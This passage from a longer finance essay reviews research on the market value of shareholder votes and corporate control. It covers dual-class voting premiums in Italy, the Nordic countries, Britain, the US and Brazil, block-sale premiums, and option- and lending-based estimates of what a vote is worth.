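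Their Italian data largely support this. The sample had 430 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the plain premium was negative in 130 of them. Bigelli and Croci then removed observations in which something other than the vote was clearly driving prices. Some non-voting shares were about to become convertible into voting shares, for instance, and others belonged to companies close to failure, where non-voting holders had a prior claim on the assets. Takeovers also distorted prices. When the German insurer Allianz absorbed its Italian subsidiary Ras in 2005, it offered €26.50 for a voting share and €55 for a non-voting one because it needed the non-voting class's approval. Removing these observations raised the average plain premium from 20.4% to 32.4%, and the dividend correction raised it to 45.6%. Only eight of the remaining 298 observations were still negative.

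Thin trading produced the strangest prices. In May 2002, eight Italian non-voting shares traded at 32% to 761% more than the voting shares of the same companies. The Italian stock exchange declared these prices economically meaningless. Nenova's measure can magnify such errors because it applies the price gap to half of the company's votes. At the clothing company Stefanel in 2008, non-voting shares made up only 0.6% of the equity and were priced at €2.80, compared with €0.39 for the voting shares. The measure therefore valued control at −308% of the company's value. A few such cases helped pull the Italian average on Nenova's measure down to 1.3%, while the plain premium in the same sample averaged 20.4%.

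In the Nordic countries, the high-vote shares are often the more thinly traded class. Bigelli and Croci cite Neumann (2003), who concluded that this lowers measured premiums in Denmark. Suppose both classes pay $5 a year and investors require a return of 10% after trading costs. If those costs are half a percentage point a year higher for the high-vote shares, investors will require 10.5% before costs and value the dividends at $47.62 instead of $50. The two classes would then trade at the same price even if the vote were worth $2.38. Nenova's figures for Denmark and Sweden are so small that the error in a liquidity adjustment could easily be larger than the figures themselves.

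In Norway, voting premiums were negative, meaning voting shares traded below the other class, partly because the law limited foreign ownership of voting shares. Foreign investors had to buy the other class, which pushed up its price. Bigelli and Croci cite Ødegaard (2007) for this explanation.

In the model by Levit and colleagues, votes can lower a share's price, so a negative premium is not always an error. This may happen in some companies, but nearly all the Italian cases had simpler explanations. The Nordic cases are harder to judge because few companies there have dividend privileges to remove and the effect of liquidity is harder to estimate.

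### Listing abroad and changing the rules at home

A foreign company that lists its shares in the United States as well as at home accepts American disclosure rules and a greater risk of lawsuits. Doidge (2004), in *US cross-listings and the private benefits of control*, found that companies with such a listing had voting premiums 43% lower than foreign companies without one (for example, 11.4% instead of 20%). The difference was still statistically significant after controls for other company and country differences, and it was larger for companies from countries that protected small investors poorly.

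This could mean that American rules stop controllers from taking as much. But as Adams and Ferreira point out, companies whose controllers take little may be more willing to list in the United States. Doidge's evidence on announcements makes it less likely that this selection explains everything. When companies announced an American listing, both share classes rose, and the low-vote class rose more. An equal percentage gain in both classes would have left the premium unchanged. News that a company has good prospects and wants capital to pursue them might lift both classes, but it doesn't explain as easily why the low-vote shares gained more.

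In Brazil, the premium depends heavily on what happens to small shareholders when control is sold. Many shareholders have tag-along rights, which let them sell to the new controller at a price linked to what the old controller received. A 2001 reform required companies with traded non-voting shares to give them one of three things: a priority dividend of 3% of book value, a dividend 10% higher than that on voting shares, or a tag-along right at 80% or more of the price paid for control. Bigelli and Croci cite research on 106 companies, 46 of which chose the tag-along right.

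Any of these choices makes non-voting shares more attractive relative to voting ones. A tag-along right does this by limiting how much more voting shareholders can receive in a takeover. If a buyer pays $100 a share for control, an 80% tag-along right guarantees non-voting shareholders at least $80, so a vote is worth at most $20 more. The right does not limit how much the current controller can take while in power. Between 1995 and 2006, Brazilian voting premiums fell when legal changes reduced the tag-along advantage of voting shares and rose when they increased it.

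Measured premiums in Brazil have varied accordingly. Nenova estimated a premium of 23.2% for 1997, but some later research found negative premiums, which were more common where companies had extended takeover offers to their non-voting shares. Souza and Fernandes, in *Prêmio por controle no mercado brasileiro*, found a positive average premium from July 2003 to June 2013. Changes in how takeovers divide the price between share classes are a more plausible explanation for much of this movement than changes in the private benefits that controllers took.

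### Why Nordic votes are cheap

Control of companies in the Nordic countries is often secure. In a survey that Adams and Ferreira cite, 59% of Swedish companies had shares with multiple votes and 48% were part of a pyramid, in which an owner controls one company through another. Secure control could by itself make votes in these countries nearly worthless.

Firmly held control can't be the whole explanation, because Italian companies had it too. In Bigelli and Croci's cleaned sample, the largest shareholder held a median of 49.7% of the votes, yet the plain premium averaged 32.4%. Nenova's figures are 1.0% for Sweden and 29.4% for Italy. If control brought the same net benefits relative to company value in both countries, a change of control would have to be roughly 29 times less likely in Sweden to explain that gap. Even if measurement problems hid most of the value of Swedish votes and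 the true figure were 5%, it would have to be about six times less likely. Smaller private benefits in Sweden probably account for at least part of the difference.

Adams and Ferreira judge the prices that buyers pay for whole controlling blocks to be reasonably consistent with Nenova's results. Those prices don't depend on whether a small shareholder's vote might ever be decisive. Strong courts and an attentive press give controlling shareholders in Nordic countries good reasons not to loot their companies.

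Takeover rules also keep premiums low. According to research that Bigelli and Croci cite, Danish law obliges a bidder to offer holders of low-vote shares the same percentage premium as holders of high-vote shares. Small investors then have little reason to pay extra for votes in the hope of a takeover, even if control is valuable and might change hands. The Toronto Stock Exchange similarly requires coattails, which are charter rules that extend takeover offers to every share class. In *The Time-Behaviour of Control Value in Canadian Dual Class Firms*, Leduc (2017) applied Nenova's measure to 61 Canadian companies from 1998 to 2014 and found an average of 1.3%.

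Private benefits of control are probably smaller in the Nordic countries than in Italy or Mexico, but the figures are a poor guide to how small, because a low value can also reflect a small chance of a contest for control. The companies in the data may not be typical either. Nenova's method works only where both share classes trade, and Gineika and Kropaitė suggest that controllers who list their high-vote shares either need capital badly or want to reduce their stakes. Controllers who gain most from control have good reason to keep those shares off the market. Adams and Ferreira add that controllers who take large private benefits may avoid selling their blocks, because a high price would be evidence of those benefits. They expect this to matter most in countries with strong law, where measured benefits are lowest.

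Some benefits of control would not appear in share prices even if everyone traded. Gineika and Kropaitė cite Holmén and Högfeldt's findings that the main benefits for Swedish controllers were reputation and pride, and that many founders would not have listed their companies without dual-class shares. A family may value these benefits highly, but it can't sell them to a bidder. Leduc's Canadian results fit this explanation, since control votes were worth significantly less in family companies than in others. Caprio and Croci found the opposite in Italy.

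A controller's pride in having control need not cost outside shareholders anything. Adams and Ferreira cite work suggesting that Swedish controllers do not enrich themselves at other shareholders' expense. The mission of a controller such as a Danish foundation or a trust is as hard to sell as pride, but pursuing it can cost outside shareholders a great deal. Bidders who don't share the mission would pay nothing for the chance to pursue it, so the price of a vote would not reflect that cost.

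## How the price gaps have changed since 1940

Nenova's ranking of countries covers only 1997, and the order could have been different in another year. In Italy, the average voting premium rose from almost nothing in 1977 to 100% in 1988, then fell to 20% by 2003. Takeover law did not change during the rise, and Italian controllers are unlikely to have become so much greedier in eleven years. Following one market over time can show what else affects the price of a vote.

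### Takeovers and the American premium

The longest American series runs from 1940 to 1978. Lease, McConnell and Mikkelson (1984), in *The Market Value of Differential Voting Rights in Closely Held Corporations*, summarize it from their 1983 study. That study compared same-day prices at month-end for 30 companies with two traded classes of common stock that differed only in their votes. In 26 companies, the shares with more votes traded at an average premium of 5.4%. In the other four, which also had voting preferred stock, they traded at a discount of a little over 1%. The average premium across all 30 companies, weighted equally, was about 4.5%.

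Premiums were higher in the 1980s. Zingales found an average of 10.5% for 94 US companies between 1984 and 1990. Cox and Roden, whose sample runs to 1999, found 7.7% overall. Premiums in their sample peaked in the late 1980s, when mergers and acquisitions also peaked.

Dividends don't explain the increase. The earlier study included only companies that treated both classes equally. At such companies in Cox and Roden's sample, the premium was 11.1%, roughly double the earlier figure.

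The takeover wave is the most likely cause of the increase. Cox and Roden found higher premiums at companies with recent news or rumors of a control contest, and at companies where insiders lacked voting control. They also cite a count by DeAngelo and DeAngelo (1985), in which high-vote holders received 83% to 200% more than other shareholders in 40% of the acquisitions of dual-class companies between 1960 and 1980. If the usual extra payment was 100%, high-vote holders received an extra 40% on average across all acquisitions. Ignoring the delay before an acquisition, a premium of 5.4% then implies that investors expected one with a probability of 13.5%, and a premium of 11.1% implies 28%. Investors in the 1980s therefore only had to think acquisitions about twice as likely as before, which is easy to believe given how common takeovers were.

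According to advisers hired by two of the companies in Cox and Roden's sample, high-vote holders were getting extra money in only 15% of takeovers by the late 1990s. That alone would lower the premium, even if acquisitions were as common and controllers took as much as before.

A change in the mix of companies may also have contributed. The New York Stock Exchange refused to list common shares with unequal votes from 1926 to 1985, so the early sample came from outside the country's main exchange. Of the 30 companies in that sample, 22 had retired their low-vote shares by 1966, and few of the 30 can appear in the later samples.

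Takeovers also fail to explain some of the early prices. In their follow-up, Lease and colleagues looked at six companies whose officers and directors held concentrated voting power and which had never received a public takeover bid. High-vote shares still traded above low-vote ones, on average, in five of the six. Neither trading volume nor price movements around major corporate events explained the difference. They also mention Arkansas Natural Gas, where high-vote shares traded at a discount well before regulators announced legal action on behalf of low-vote shareholders. Those shareholders eventually won an extra dividend and an exchange into high-vote stock, which investors may have expected.

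### Britain's argument over non-voting shares

The voting premium at the typical British dual-class company was about zero in the mid-1950s. It then rose and fell sharply several times before 1970, at many companies at once. Braggion and Giannetti (2013), in *Public Debate and Stock Prices*, connect these swings to a long public debate about whether companies should issue dual-class shares.

The argument over non-voting shares began in February 1956, when a London Stock Exchange committee recommended that companies label them as such. For the next two years, fund managers criticized the shares almost every month, often at their own annual meetings. From 1959 the exchange and other bodies defended the shares, and companies that had paused issuing them resumed. Criticism resumed in 1964, after the American carmaker Chrysler bought a stake in Rootes Motors on terms that gave limited-voting shareholders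 little.

Braggion and Giannetti used software to count negative words in 1,876 articles from *The Times* and the *Financial Times*. When the monthly score based on this count was one standard deviation higher, the voting premium was nine percentage points higher. Because articles about particular companies might contain real news, they ran a second test using only opinions from prominent people in business and politics, who were repeating familiar arguments. The premium was 2.4 points higher in months with at least one hostile opinion, compared with a median premium of about 7%.

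The number of opinions used in the second test is uncertain. The 2013 paper describes 112 stories as opinions, but an earlier draft, *At the Origins of the Non-Voting Shares' Discount* (Braggion and Giannetti, 2012), divides 112 relevant stories into 49 opinions and 63 stories about particular companies. The test probably used only the 49 opinions, because the later paper's data average about three stories a year, or just under 50 over the whole period. If so, the test did exclude company news, but it is based on few stories.

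A bigger problem is that nearly 90% of the dual-class companies had issued preference shares rather than ordinary shares with limited votes. Preference shares have first claim on dividends, so their price can diverge from the ordinary share's for reasons unrelated to votes. A stock market boom, for instance, might raise the price of ordinary shares at every company more than the price of preference shares. This probably helps to explain why the average premium was 49% when the median was only 7%. Braggion and Giannetti controlled for market returns and found a similar link with hostile coverage when they looked only at companies with limited-voting ordinary shares, which provide cleaner evidence.

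### Shares that are hard to arbitrage

Hostile coverage could have raised the premium because investors learned something about future payouts, or because they simply liked non-voting shares less. Braggion and Giannetti tried to distinguish these explanations by examining how easily traders could profit from mispricing.

Suppose a voting share trades at £1.10 and a non-voting share at £1.00, and a trader thinks the gap should be 5p. The trader can buy the non-voting share and sell a borrowed voting share, which earns 5p if the gap narrows as expected, whether the company does well or badly. But if the shares are volatile, the gap may widen first and force the trader out at a loss, and if they are illiquid, getting out is expensive. Mispricing should therefore last longer in volatile and illiquid shares. There is no obvious reason for news about payouts to affect those shares more than others.

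The effect of hostile opinions was larger for shares that were volatile or had wide gaps between buying and selling prices. The estimates imply an effect of about six points at a company with average trading costs and roughly zero at one with costs a standard deviation lower. But these differences are significant only at the 10% level, and controllers may also have been able to take more from illiquid companies, so the test isn't decisive.

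Later returns are stronger evidence. In the quarter after a month with hostile opinions, voting shares returned 1.5 percentage points less than limited-voting shares of the same company. A rise in the premium from 7% to 9.4% makes voting shares about 2.2% more expensive relative to limited-voting shares, so roughly two thirds of the effect disappeared within three months. If investors had learned something true about payouts, there would have been no reason for prices to reverse. The premium initially rose because limited-voting shares fell in price, while voting shares barely moved.

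Sentiment can therefore account for part of a voting premium. Braggion and Giannetti do not claim that newspapers caused this sentiment, since coverage may have reflected what investors already thought. Sentiment also did not account for the whole premium. Until 1968, a bidder in Britain could gain control by paying extra for the voting shares alone, and premiums were higher in months with many acquisitions. The Rootes deal also showed what a vote could be worth. According to Cox and Roden, Megginson studied 152 British dual-class companies from 1955 to 1982 and found an average premium of 13.3%. Bidders acquired 43 of those companies and made better offers to high-vote holders in 37 cases.

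Sentiment of this kind raises the cost of equity because investors who dislike the shares pay less for the same expected payouts. The effect in Britain was small. A 2.2% lower price would raise a required return of 10% to about 10.2%, and only while the discount lasted.

Some institutions refused to buy new limited-voting shares at all, which was probably a greater problem, and several companies had trouble issuing them. The share of British commercial and industrial companies with equal votes rose from 41% in 1964 to 58% in 1986. In the 2012 draft of the paper published as *Changing corporate governance norms* (2019), Braggion and Giannetti suggest that a norm in favor of equal votes may have emerged. A norm would affect the cost of equity for longer than a spell of poor investor sentiment would.

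### Italy's rise and fall

Italian companies could issue non-voting shares from 1974. Caprio and Croci followed 116 that did, and these are their year-end figures for selected years.

| Year | Average premium | Median premium | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 3% | 3% | 2 |
| 1982 | 42% | 28% | 15 |
| 1985 | 29% | 29% | 30 |
| 1986 | 69% | 73% | 63 |
| 1988 | 100% | 86% | 76 |
| 1990 | 57% | 45% | 81 |
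| 1992 | 83% | 63% | 84 |
| 1998 | 38% | 33% | 62 |
| 1999 | 54% | 45% | 60 |
| 2003 | 20% | 10% | 35 |

The 82% premium that Zingales found in Milan comes from 1987 to 1990, when premiums were the highest in the series, so it is above the normal level for Italy. Caprio and Croci's average for the same four years is similar, at 77%.

Other things equal, premiums were about 27 percentage points higher at companies controlled by a family than at those controlled by a financial institution or another company. They were about 30 points higher at companies with no shareholder above 10%, where a contest for control was easier to imagine. An extra 20 non-voting shares for every 100 voting shares went with a premium about 20 points higher.

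Neither factor explains the jump from 29% to 69% in 1986, since families controlled a slightly smaller share of the companies that year than the year before. But the number of companies in the sample more than doubled. In Caprio and Croci's regressions, each additional company with non-voting shares on the market goes with a premium 0.87 points higher, so 33 more companies would account for about 29 of the 41 points. The large supply of new non-voting shares may have pushed down their price. Italy had also introduced mutual funds in 1984, and Caprio and Croci suggest that the funds preferred voting shares, though they had no data on what the funds bought. If either explanation is right, much of the rise came from supply and demand for the two kinds of share rather than from what controllers took.

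Stronger investor protection may explain the fall. A 1998 law strengthened the rights of minority shareholders, and premiums were about 20 points lower in the following years. The extra premium at family companies also shrank by almost 19 points, as one would expect if families had less to gain from control. But the law's overall effect disappears once Caprio and Croci account for interest rates and the number of companies with non-voting shares. The law may still have mattered. If it made non-voting shares less useful to controllers, companies would have retired them for that reason, and adjusting for the number of companies would hide part of the law's effect.

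Takeovers became more common, so a decline in them can't explain the fall in premiums. Only 13 of the 73 mergers and acquisitions in the sample came before 1992, when premiums were highest. Most of the bidders were controlling shareholders reorganizing their own groups, so even the later deals were rarely contests for control. Family control also became more common, rising from 68% of the companies in 1992 to 76% in 2003, which should have raised the average premium slightly.

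### South Korea's uncertain starting point

South Korea amended its company law in 2025 so that directors owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the company, and large listed companies must allow cumulative voting. Cumulative voting lets small shareholders put all their votes behind one board candidate. Further reforms followed in 2026.

These changes could either narrow or widen the discount on non-voting preferred shares. A stronger duty to shareholders should narrow it by leaving controllers less to take, while cumulative voting would widen it by making a small holder's votes more useful. A wider discount after the reforms would therefore not mean that the reforms had failed to protect investors.

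Even the starting point for Korea is unclear. Chung and Kim (1999), cited by Cox and Roden, found an average premium of 9.6%, while Nenova's figure for 1997, taken at face value, implies at least 137%. Both estimates date from the 1990s, so they don't show how far the discount has moved since the reforms.

### Whether premiums will stay low

Italian premiums kept falling after 2003. Sancetta, Cucari and Esposito De Falco (2018), in *Positive or Negative Voting Premium*, looked at prices from 2007 to 2017 and found that negative premiums had become more common than positive ones. They attribute the negative premiums to features of the companies, regulation, illiquidity and risks for which shareholders were not compensated.

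The extra dividends on Italian non-voting shares also make the price gap understate a vote's value by more when share prices fall, as they did in 2008, so part of the apparent decline is probably measurement error.

The companies included in the average have also changed. Sancetta and colleagues report that the number of Italian companies with non-voting shares fell from 70 in 1998 to 19 in 2015. Many had unified their share classes. Caprio and Croci counted 36 unifications, 25 of them between 1998 and 2003, and found some evidence that premiums were lower across the market in years with many unifications. Investors who expect a non-voting share to gain a vote soon will pay nearly as much for it as for a voting share, however much the controlling shareholder takes from the company in the meantime.

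Better investor protection probably accounts for part of the Italian decline, but the evidence doesn't show how much. In the United States, where the late-1980s peak coincided with a merger boom, changes in takeover activity are a better explanation. Either cause could reverse, especially the American one, and investors' tastes can change even faster. The typical British premium was about zero in 1955 and the Italian average was 3% in 1977, but neither was a reliable guide to later premiums. A company that expects to sell low-vote shares for many years can't assume the discount will still be small when it next needs money.

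## What buyers pay for a controlling block and for a single vote

Ordinary voting premiums reflect trades by small investors, who buy and sell a few votes at a time and will never run the company. The price of a controlling block shows what control is worth to someone who intends to use it. Researchers have also estimated the price of a single vote at a single shareholder meeting. The results differ so widely that whether votes are cheap depends on which votes are being sold.

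### Buying control outright

Barclay and Holderness (1989) devised the standard way to value a controlling block. When a large block changes hands in a private sale, they compare its price per share with the market price just after the announcement. The market price then reflects the cash flows that investors expect under the new controller. If the buyer of the block paid more than that, the extra should be the price of the private benefits. As a fraction of the company's equity, this gives

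value of control = (block price − market price) / market price × block's share of the equity

In January 1999, the Ofer brothers bought 53% of Israel Corporation for 508 shekels a share, and the market price after the announcement was 363. They paid a 40% premium on 53% of the equity, so control was worth about 21% of the company's market value.

Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, applied this method to 393 sales in 39 countries. Control was worth 14% of the equity on average, and country averages ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil. A more detailed 2002 draft of the paper covers 412 sales between 1990 and 2000. Its average is also 14% when countries are weighted equally, but 10% when sales are weighted equally.

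The table compares the draft's figures with Nenova's estimates from share price gaps. Both are percentages of the company's market value.

| Country | From share price gaps | From block sales, average | From block sales, median | Block sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 36.4 | 34 | 47 | 5 |
| Italy | 29.4 | 37 | 16 | 8 |
| South Korea | 28.9 | 16 | 17 | 6 |
| France | 28.1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Australia | 23.2 | 2 | 1 | 13 |
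| Brazil | 23.2 | 65 | 49 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 9.6 | 2 | 1 | 43 |
| Germany | 9.5 | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| United States | 2.0 | 2 | 2 | 47 |
| Sweden | 1.0 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Denmark | 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

The two methods agree on the United States and Germany but differ widely on Australia and Brazil. Dyck and Zingales attribute the gaps to sample selection. Owners are more likely to create two share classes when control is valuable, so in a country where few companies have them, those few tend to be companies where control is unusually valuable. Only 1% of listed Australian companies had two traded classes, compared with 59% in Brazil. This percentage alone explained 76% of the variation in the gap between the two methods' raw estimates.

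Sweden and Denmark, where votes looked almost worthless in 1997, have higher figures in the sales of controlling blocks. Five Danish sales are too few to prove much, and the medians are lower than the averages. Still, one would expect higher figures if secure control had kept the market price of Nordic votes below the value of control.

### Bargaining over the block

The method understates private benefits when the buyer will run the company better and doesn't pay the seller for all of the improvement. Suppose a seller owns 40 million of a company's 100 million shares. Each share's cash-flow rights are worth $50 under the seller and $60 under the buyer, and either would get $300 million in private benefits. The block is worth $2.3 billion to the seller and $2.7 billion to the buyer.

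Dyck and Zingales estimate that sellers capture about two thirds of the gain from such a deal, which here implies a price of about $2.57 billion, or $64.17 a share. The market price rises to $60, so the measured private benefits are $4.17 a share on 40 million shares, or $167 million, a little over half of the true amount. If a desperate seller accepted $2.3 billion, the block price would be $57.50 a share and the measured value of control would be negative.

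Japan's average premium for a controlling block, −4%, may reflect the sellers' weak bargaining position. In most of the Japanese cases, a company in financial trouble gave up control by issuing new shares to the buyer. Correcting for bargaining power raises the American average from 1.8% to 3.5%.

Overpayment doesn't seem to explain the positive figures, since listed buyers' share prices did not fall on average when they announced their purchases. Undisclosed terms are a more plausible source of error, because the parties to a third of the sales never revealed them. But nondisclosure was, if anything, more common in countries where control was expensive, so it probably makes the differences between countries look smaller than they are.

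The size of the block also affects the price. Nicodano and Sembenelli (2004) note that Barclay and Holderness set the minimum block size at 5% of the votes, which often gives a buyer influence rather than control. Dyck and Zingales required the buyer to cross 20%, and found that control was worth 9.6 percentage points more when the block carried a majority, but a majority made little difference in the American sales.

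### Law, newspapers and tax inspectors

Dyck and Zingales tested which factors keep the value of control down. When they tested each factor separately, tax compliance had the largest effect. A country one standard deviation better on that measure had a value of control 10.7 points lower. The same improvement was associated with a fall of 8.0 points for accounting standards, 6.8 for law enforcement, 5.8 for newspaper circulation, 5.5 for competition law and 3.8 for shareholders' formal rights.

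Tax inspectors incidentally protect small shareholders. A controller who sells the company's oil cheaply to a firm they own reduces the company's taxable profit as well as its dividends. The tax office will pay for an investigation that a shareholder with a hundred shares won't, and it has powers that no shareholder has. Newspapers protect shareholders by embarrassing directors. After failing to win a shareholder vote at the retailer Sears, the activist investor Robert Monks bought a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* that named the company's directors and called them "non-performing assets". The directors then adopted all of his proposals.

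When Dyck and Zingales put all the significant factors into one regression, only newspaper circulation and tax compliance remained significant. Countries with high tax compliance also tend to have good courts, so data from 39 countries can't show which of these matters most. Later data support the general pattern. Nguyen and Liu (2011), in *International private benefits of control*, found that investor protection still reduced private benefits between 1999 and 2007, and that the benefits had become smaller over time.

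The value of control also depends on the buyer. Buyers paid less when their home country protected investors better than the target's country did, presumably because they expected to extract fewer private benefits from control.

These checks work against a controller who takes money and hides it. They do little to restrain a trust that openly gives up revenue for its mission, because it has nothing to hide from the tax office and newspapers may praise it. The low American figure therefore shows that controllers in the United States have trouble enriching themselves, but self-enrichment is not the main risk for investors in a trust-controlled company.

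### When one class gets a better offer

A bidder for a dual-class company can offer a different price for each class. The film studio Skydance did this when it merged with Paramount, the owner of CBS, in a deal agreed in July 2024 and completed in 2025. Holders of Paramount's voting Class A shares could take $23 a share in cash, and holders of its non-voting Class B shares could take $15, with a limit on the total cash for Class B (Paramount, 2024). The cash offer was therefore 53% higher for a voting share.

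The offer was 28% above the market price of Class A a week earlier and 48% above that of Class B, which implies earlier prices of about $17.97 and $10.14. The premium for a vote was therefore already about $7.83, and it rose to $8 in the deal. Because both classes gained roughly $5 a share, the premium fell from 77% to 53% of the Class B price.

The votes of small Class A holders could not have affected the outcome. National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, owned 77.4% of Class A and had approved the deal in writing, and no other shareholder had to agree. Skydance probably paid for those votes because $15 would have been below the shares' market price and would have invited lawsuits. Cyprus Mail's *Paramount Skydance merger deal ends Redstone era* (2024) reported that Skydance improved the family's legal protection against lawsuits. Because the market already prices the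 vote, small holders can earn money from it even when it has no power.

Skydance's investors bought National Amusements separately for $2.4 billion including debt. NBC New York put the equity portion at $1.75 billion. The announced terms imply that Paramount had about 41 million Class A and 629 million Class B shares. At the prices offered to the public, National Amusements' holdings were worth about $1.2 billion. The other $1.2 billion paid for control and a chain of cinemas with 759 screens. Control therefore cost at most about 12% of Paramount's equity at the offer prices, assuming the cinemas were worth nothing. The family owned 9.5% of that equity, so control could have been worth more to it than its claim on the company's profits.

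### Rules that force equal treatment

If a rule had required Skydance to offer every public shareholder the same price, paying them all $23 a share would have cost about $4.8 billion more. With the same total budget, Skydance could have offered about $15.12 a share, and small Class A holders would have lost nearly all of their extra payment. This is why such rules hold voting premiums down.

Some takeover rules require the buyer of a controlling block to offer the same price to all other shareholders. When Dyck and Zingales collected their data, Britain's code applied this requirement to anyone who bought 30% or more of a company, so they could use only British sales below 30%. More than a quarter of those sales were for between 29% and 30%, which suggests that buyers deliberately stayed just below the threshold.

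Coattails also force equal treatment, yet roughly three quarters of the voting premium remained with them in place, according to a study by Maynes that Levit and colleagues cite. Investors may have thought that a determined bidder would find a way around the coattails, which could explain some of the remaining premium.

### Building a share without a vote

Most companies have only one class of shares, so the prices of voting and non-voting shares can't be compared. In *The Market Value of Corporate Votes*, Kalay, Karakaş and Pant (2014) instead constructed a non-voting share from options. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and a put option is the right to sell one at a fixed price.

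Suppose a share trades at $50 and will pay no dividend for three months. An investor buys a call and sells a put, both with a strike price of $50 and expiring in three months, and buys enough government bills to have $50 on that date. If the share is then above $50, the investor uses the call to buy it for $50. If it is below $50, the owner of the put makes the investor buy it for $50. The package therefore has the same financial result as owning the share, but it carries no vote in the meantime.

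non-voting share = call price − put price + present value of the fixed price

If the call costs $2.55, the put sells for $2.00 and the bills cost $49.40, the package costs $49.95. The real share costs five cents more, so three months of voting rights are worth 0.1% of its price. If the share pays dividends during those months, the package must also include their present value, because its holder does not receive them.

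Small errors can greatly change the estimated value of a vote. If the correct interest rate were 0.4 percentage points a year lower, the bills would cost five cents more and the vote would seem to be worth nothing. Owners of most American share options can also exercise them before they expire, which changes the options' prices. A gap between the prices of the share and the package can also persist because the share is hard to borrow. To profit from the gap, a trader has to borrow the share for a fee, sell it and buy the package. Kalay and colleagues regard the value of the vote as part of the cost of borrowing, but shares can be hard to borrow for other reasons.

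The timing of the gaps suggests that votes account for at least some of them. Kalay and colleagues found that the measured value of a vote rose around special shareholder meetings, mergers and campaigns by activist hedge funds. It also rose with the options' time to expiry, as expected if a longer period without votes means missing more decisions. In a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Kalay, Karakas and Pant (2011) put the average for American companies between 1996 and 2007 at 1.58% of the share price per year.

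### Borrowed votes and record dates

A vote can also change hands without the share's cash flows. Companies fix a record date before each meeting, and whoever holds a share on that date may vote it. Someone who borrows shares over the record date gets the votes, then returns the shares and any dividends to the lender, who keeps the cash-flow rights throughout. Adams and Ferreira point out that such loans don't trigger disclosure, because the lender is formally still the economic owner.

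If lenders valued their votes, borrowing shares should cost more around the record date. Christoffersen and others (2007) looked for this increase in lending fees, and Levit and colleagues cite them among the studies that found a negligible price for a vote. The average across three lending studies is 0.02% of the share price, or one cent on a $50 share. At that price, 10 million votes would cost $100,000, if the borrower could find enough lenders. This could be a bargain for an investor who needs them to win a close merger vote.

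Votes cost about ten times as much when researchers infer their price from options rather than from lending fees. In *Decoupling Voting and Cash Flow Rights*, Speit, Voss and Danis present a model in which activists buy votes in both markets even though votes are cheaper in the lending market. If the model is right, the lending fee isn't the full price of acquiring enough votes to influence the outcome.

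Fos and Holderness (2023) used the record date differently. A buyer gets a vote at the coming meeting only if they buy the share before that date. The share price should therefore drop by the value of the vote just afterward, much as it drops when a buyer no longer gets the next dividend.

The drop in share price at the record date is hard to detect because prices move every day for other reasons. If a typical daily movement is 2%, a researcher needs about 2,000 meetings to distinguish a drop of 0.09% from chance. Levit and colleagues found two studies that estimate the drop, one at 0.09% and the other at 1.40%. The average of the two, 0.75%, is far from both estimates.

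### Forty studies side by side

Levit and colleagues collected results from 40 studies with data from 1940 to 2018, took one average from each study, and summarized the averages by method. All figures are percentages of the share price.

| Method | Average | Median | Range | Studies | Studies with some negative values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of two share classes | 22.68 | 13.58 | 4.07 to 81.50 | 23 | 18 |
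| Sales of blocks | 20.27 | 16.81 | 6.79 to 46.96 | 6 | 4 |
| Takeover offers to two share classes | 42.16 | 26.59 | 12.27 to 130.7 | 5 | 0 |
| Options | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.37 | 5 | 5 |
| Share lending | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 3 | 0 |
| Record dates | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.09 to 1.40 | 2 | 0 |

Some studies used more than one method, so the counts add up to more than 40. The samples come from different countries and decades, and Levit and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive.

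Part of the spread comes from how many votes the buyer gets. A dual-class premium is the price of one more vote, while the price of a block reflects the average value of many votes bought together. Suppose a non-voting share trades at $50, a voting share trades at $60, and a bidder pays $72 for each voting share in a controlling block. The dual-class premium is 20% ($60 over $50), the block premium is also 20% ($72 over $60), and the takeover premium is 44% ($72 over $50). The real averages fit this arithmetic surprisingly well, but they come from such different samples that the fit may be luck.

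The price of a vote also depends on whether it comes with a share. Small shareholders will lend a vote for almost nothing but sell their shares only at a rising price, which helps explain why the lowest figures in the table come from lending.

The largest differences probably arise because the estimates cover different lengths of time. The price of a voting share includes the value of its votes at every future meeting, while estimates from options, loans and record dates cover a year at most and often only one meeting. The 1.58% a year that Kalay and colleagues found is equivalent to about 0.20% over a month and a half, the same as the average for option studies in the table. But if votes are worth 1.58% of an unchanging share price every year, and investors discount at 10%, all future votes together are worth 15.8% of the price, slightly more than the median dual-class premium.

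Assuming one meeting a year, the same calculation gives 0.9% and 14% for the two record-date estimates, but only 0.2% for the lending figure. The short duration of a loan therefore can't explain why borrowed votes are so cheap.

### Which of these figures are small

The averages for share classes, blocks and takeover offers don't support the argument that outside control costs investors little. Even the lowest dual-class study in the table found 4.07%, and the lowest block study found 6.79%. The option figure is small only because it covers a short period. If the gap is the price of votes, an investor who buys the share and never uses the vote gives up 1.58% a year compared with one who holds the package of options. That loss isn't negligible, though a company without meaningful votes wouldn't necessarily have to pay that much more for its equity, since it could sell to investors who never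 wanted votes.

The lending price and the lower record-date estimate are both small, but each is the price of one vote at one meeting. In a trust-controlled company, all the outside shareholders together cannot choose the board at any meeting.

The American block sales are better evidence. Those buyers got control, or something close to it, and on average paid 2% of the value of the company's equity for it, or 3.5% after the correction for bargaining. That is small, so most American controllers probably can't take much for themselves. But the average covers a wide range, from −20% to 40%, and controllers who take the most may be the least willing to sell.

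Even an accurate block premium can be far smaller than the loss to other shareholders. Suppose a controlling block carries only 5% of a company's cash-flow rights. Shares are worth $50 under the present controller and will be worth $40 under the buyer, and the seller gets no private benefits. The seller will accept $50 a share for the block. After the announcement, the market price falls to $40, so the buyer has paid 25% more than the market price for 5% of the equity. Measured this way, control is worth 1.25% of the company, although the other shareholders' shares have lost 20% of their value.

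When founders give a trust voting rights without cash-flow rights, the trust pays nothing for them, so there is no block premium to measure.

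## How the market values companies whose insiders hold extra votes

When a trust gets its votes without paying for them, there is no sale to study, but outside investors still have to decide what to pay for the company's shares. The closest evidence comes from comparing companies whose insiders hold extra votes with companies whose insiders don't. These comparisons are more direct evidence of the control discount than the price of a vote is, because they include harm that lowers the value of both share classes equally.

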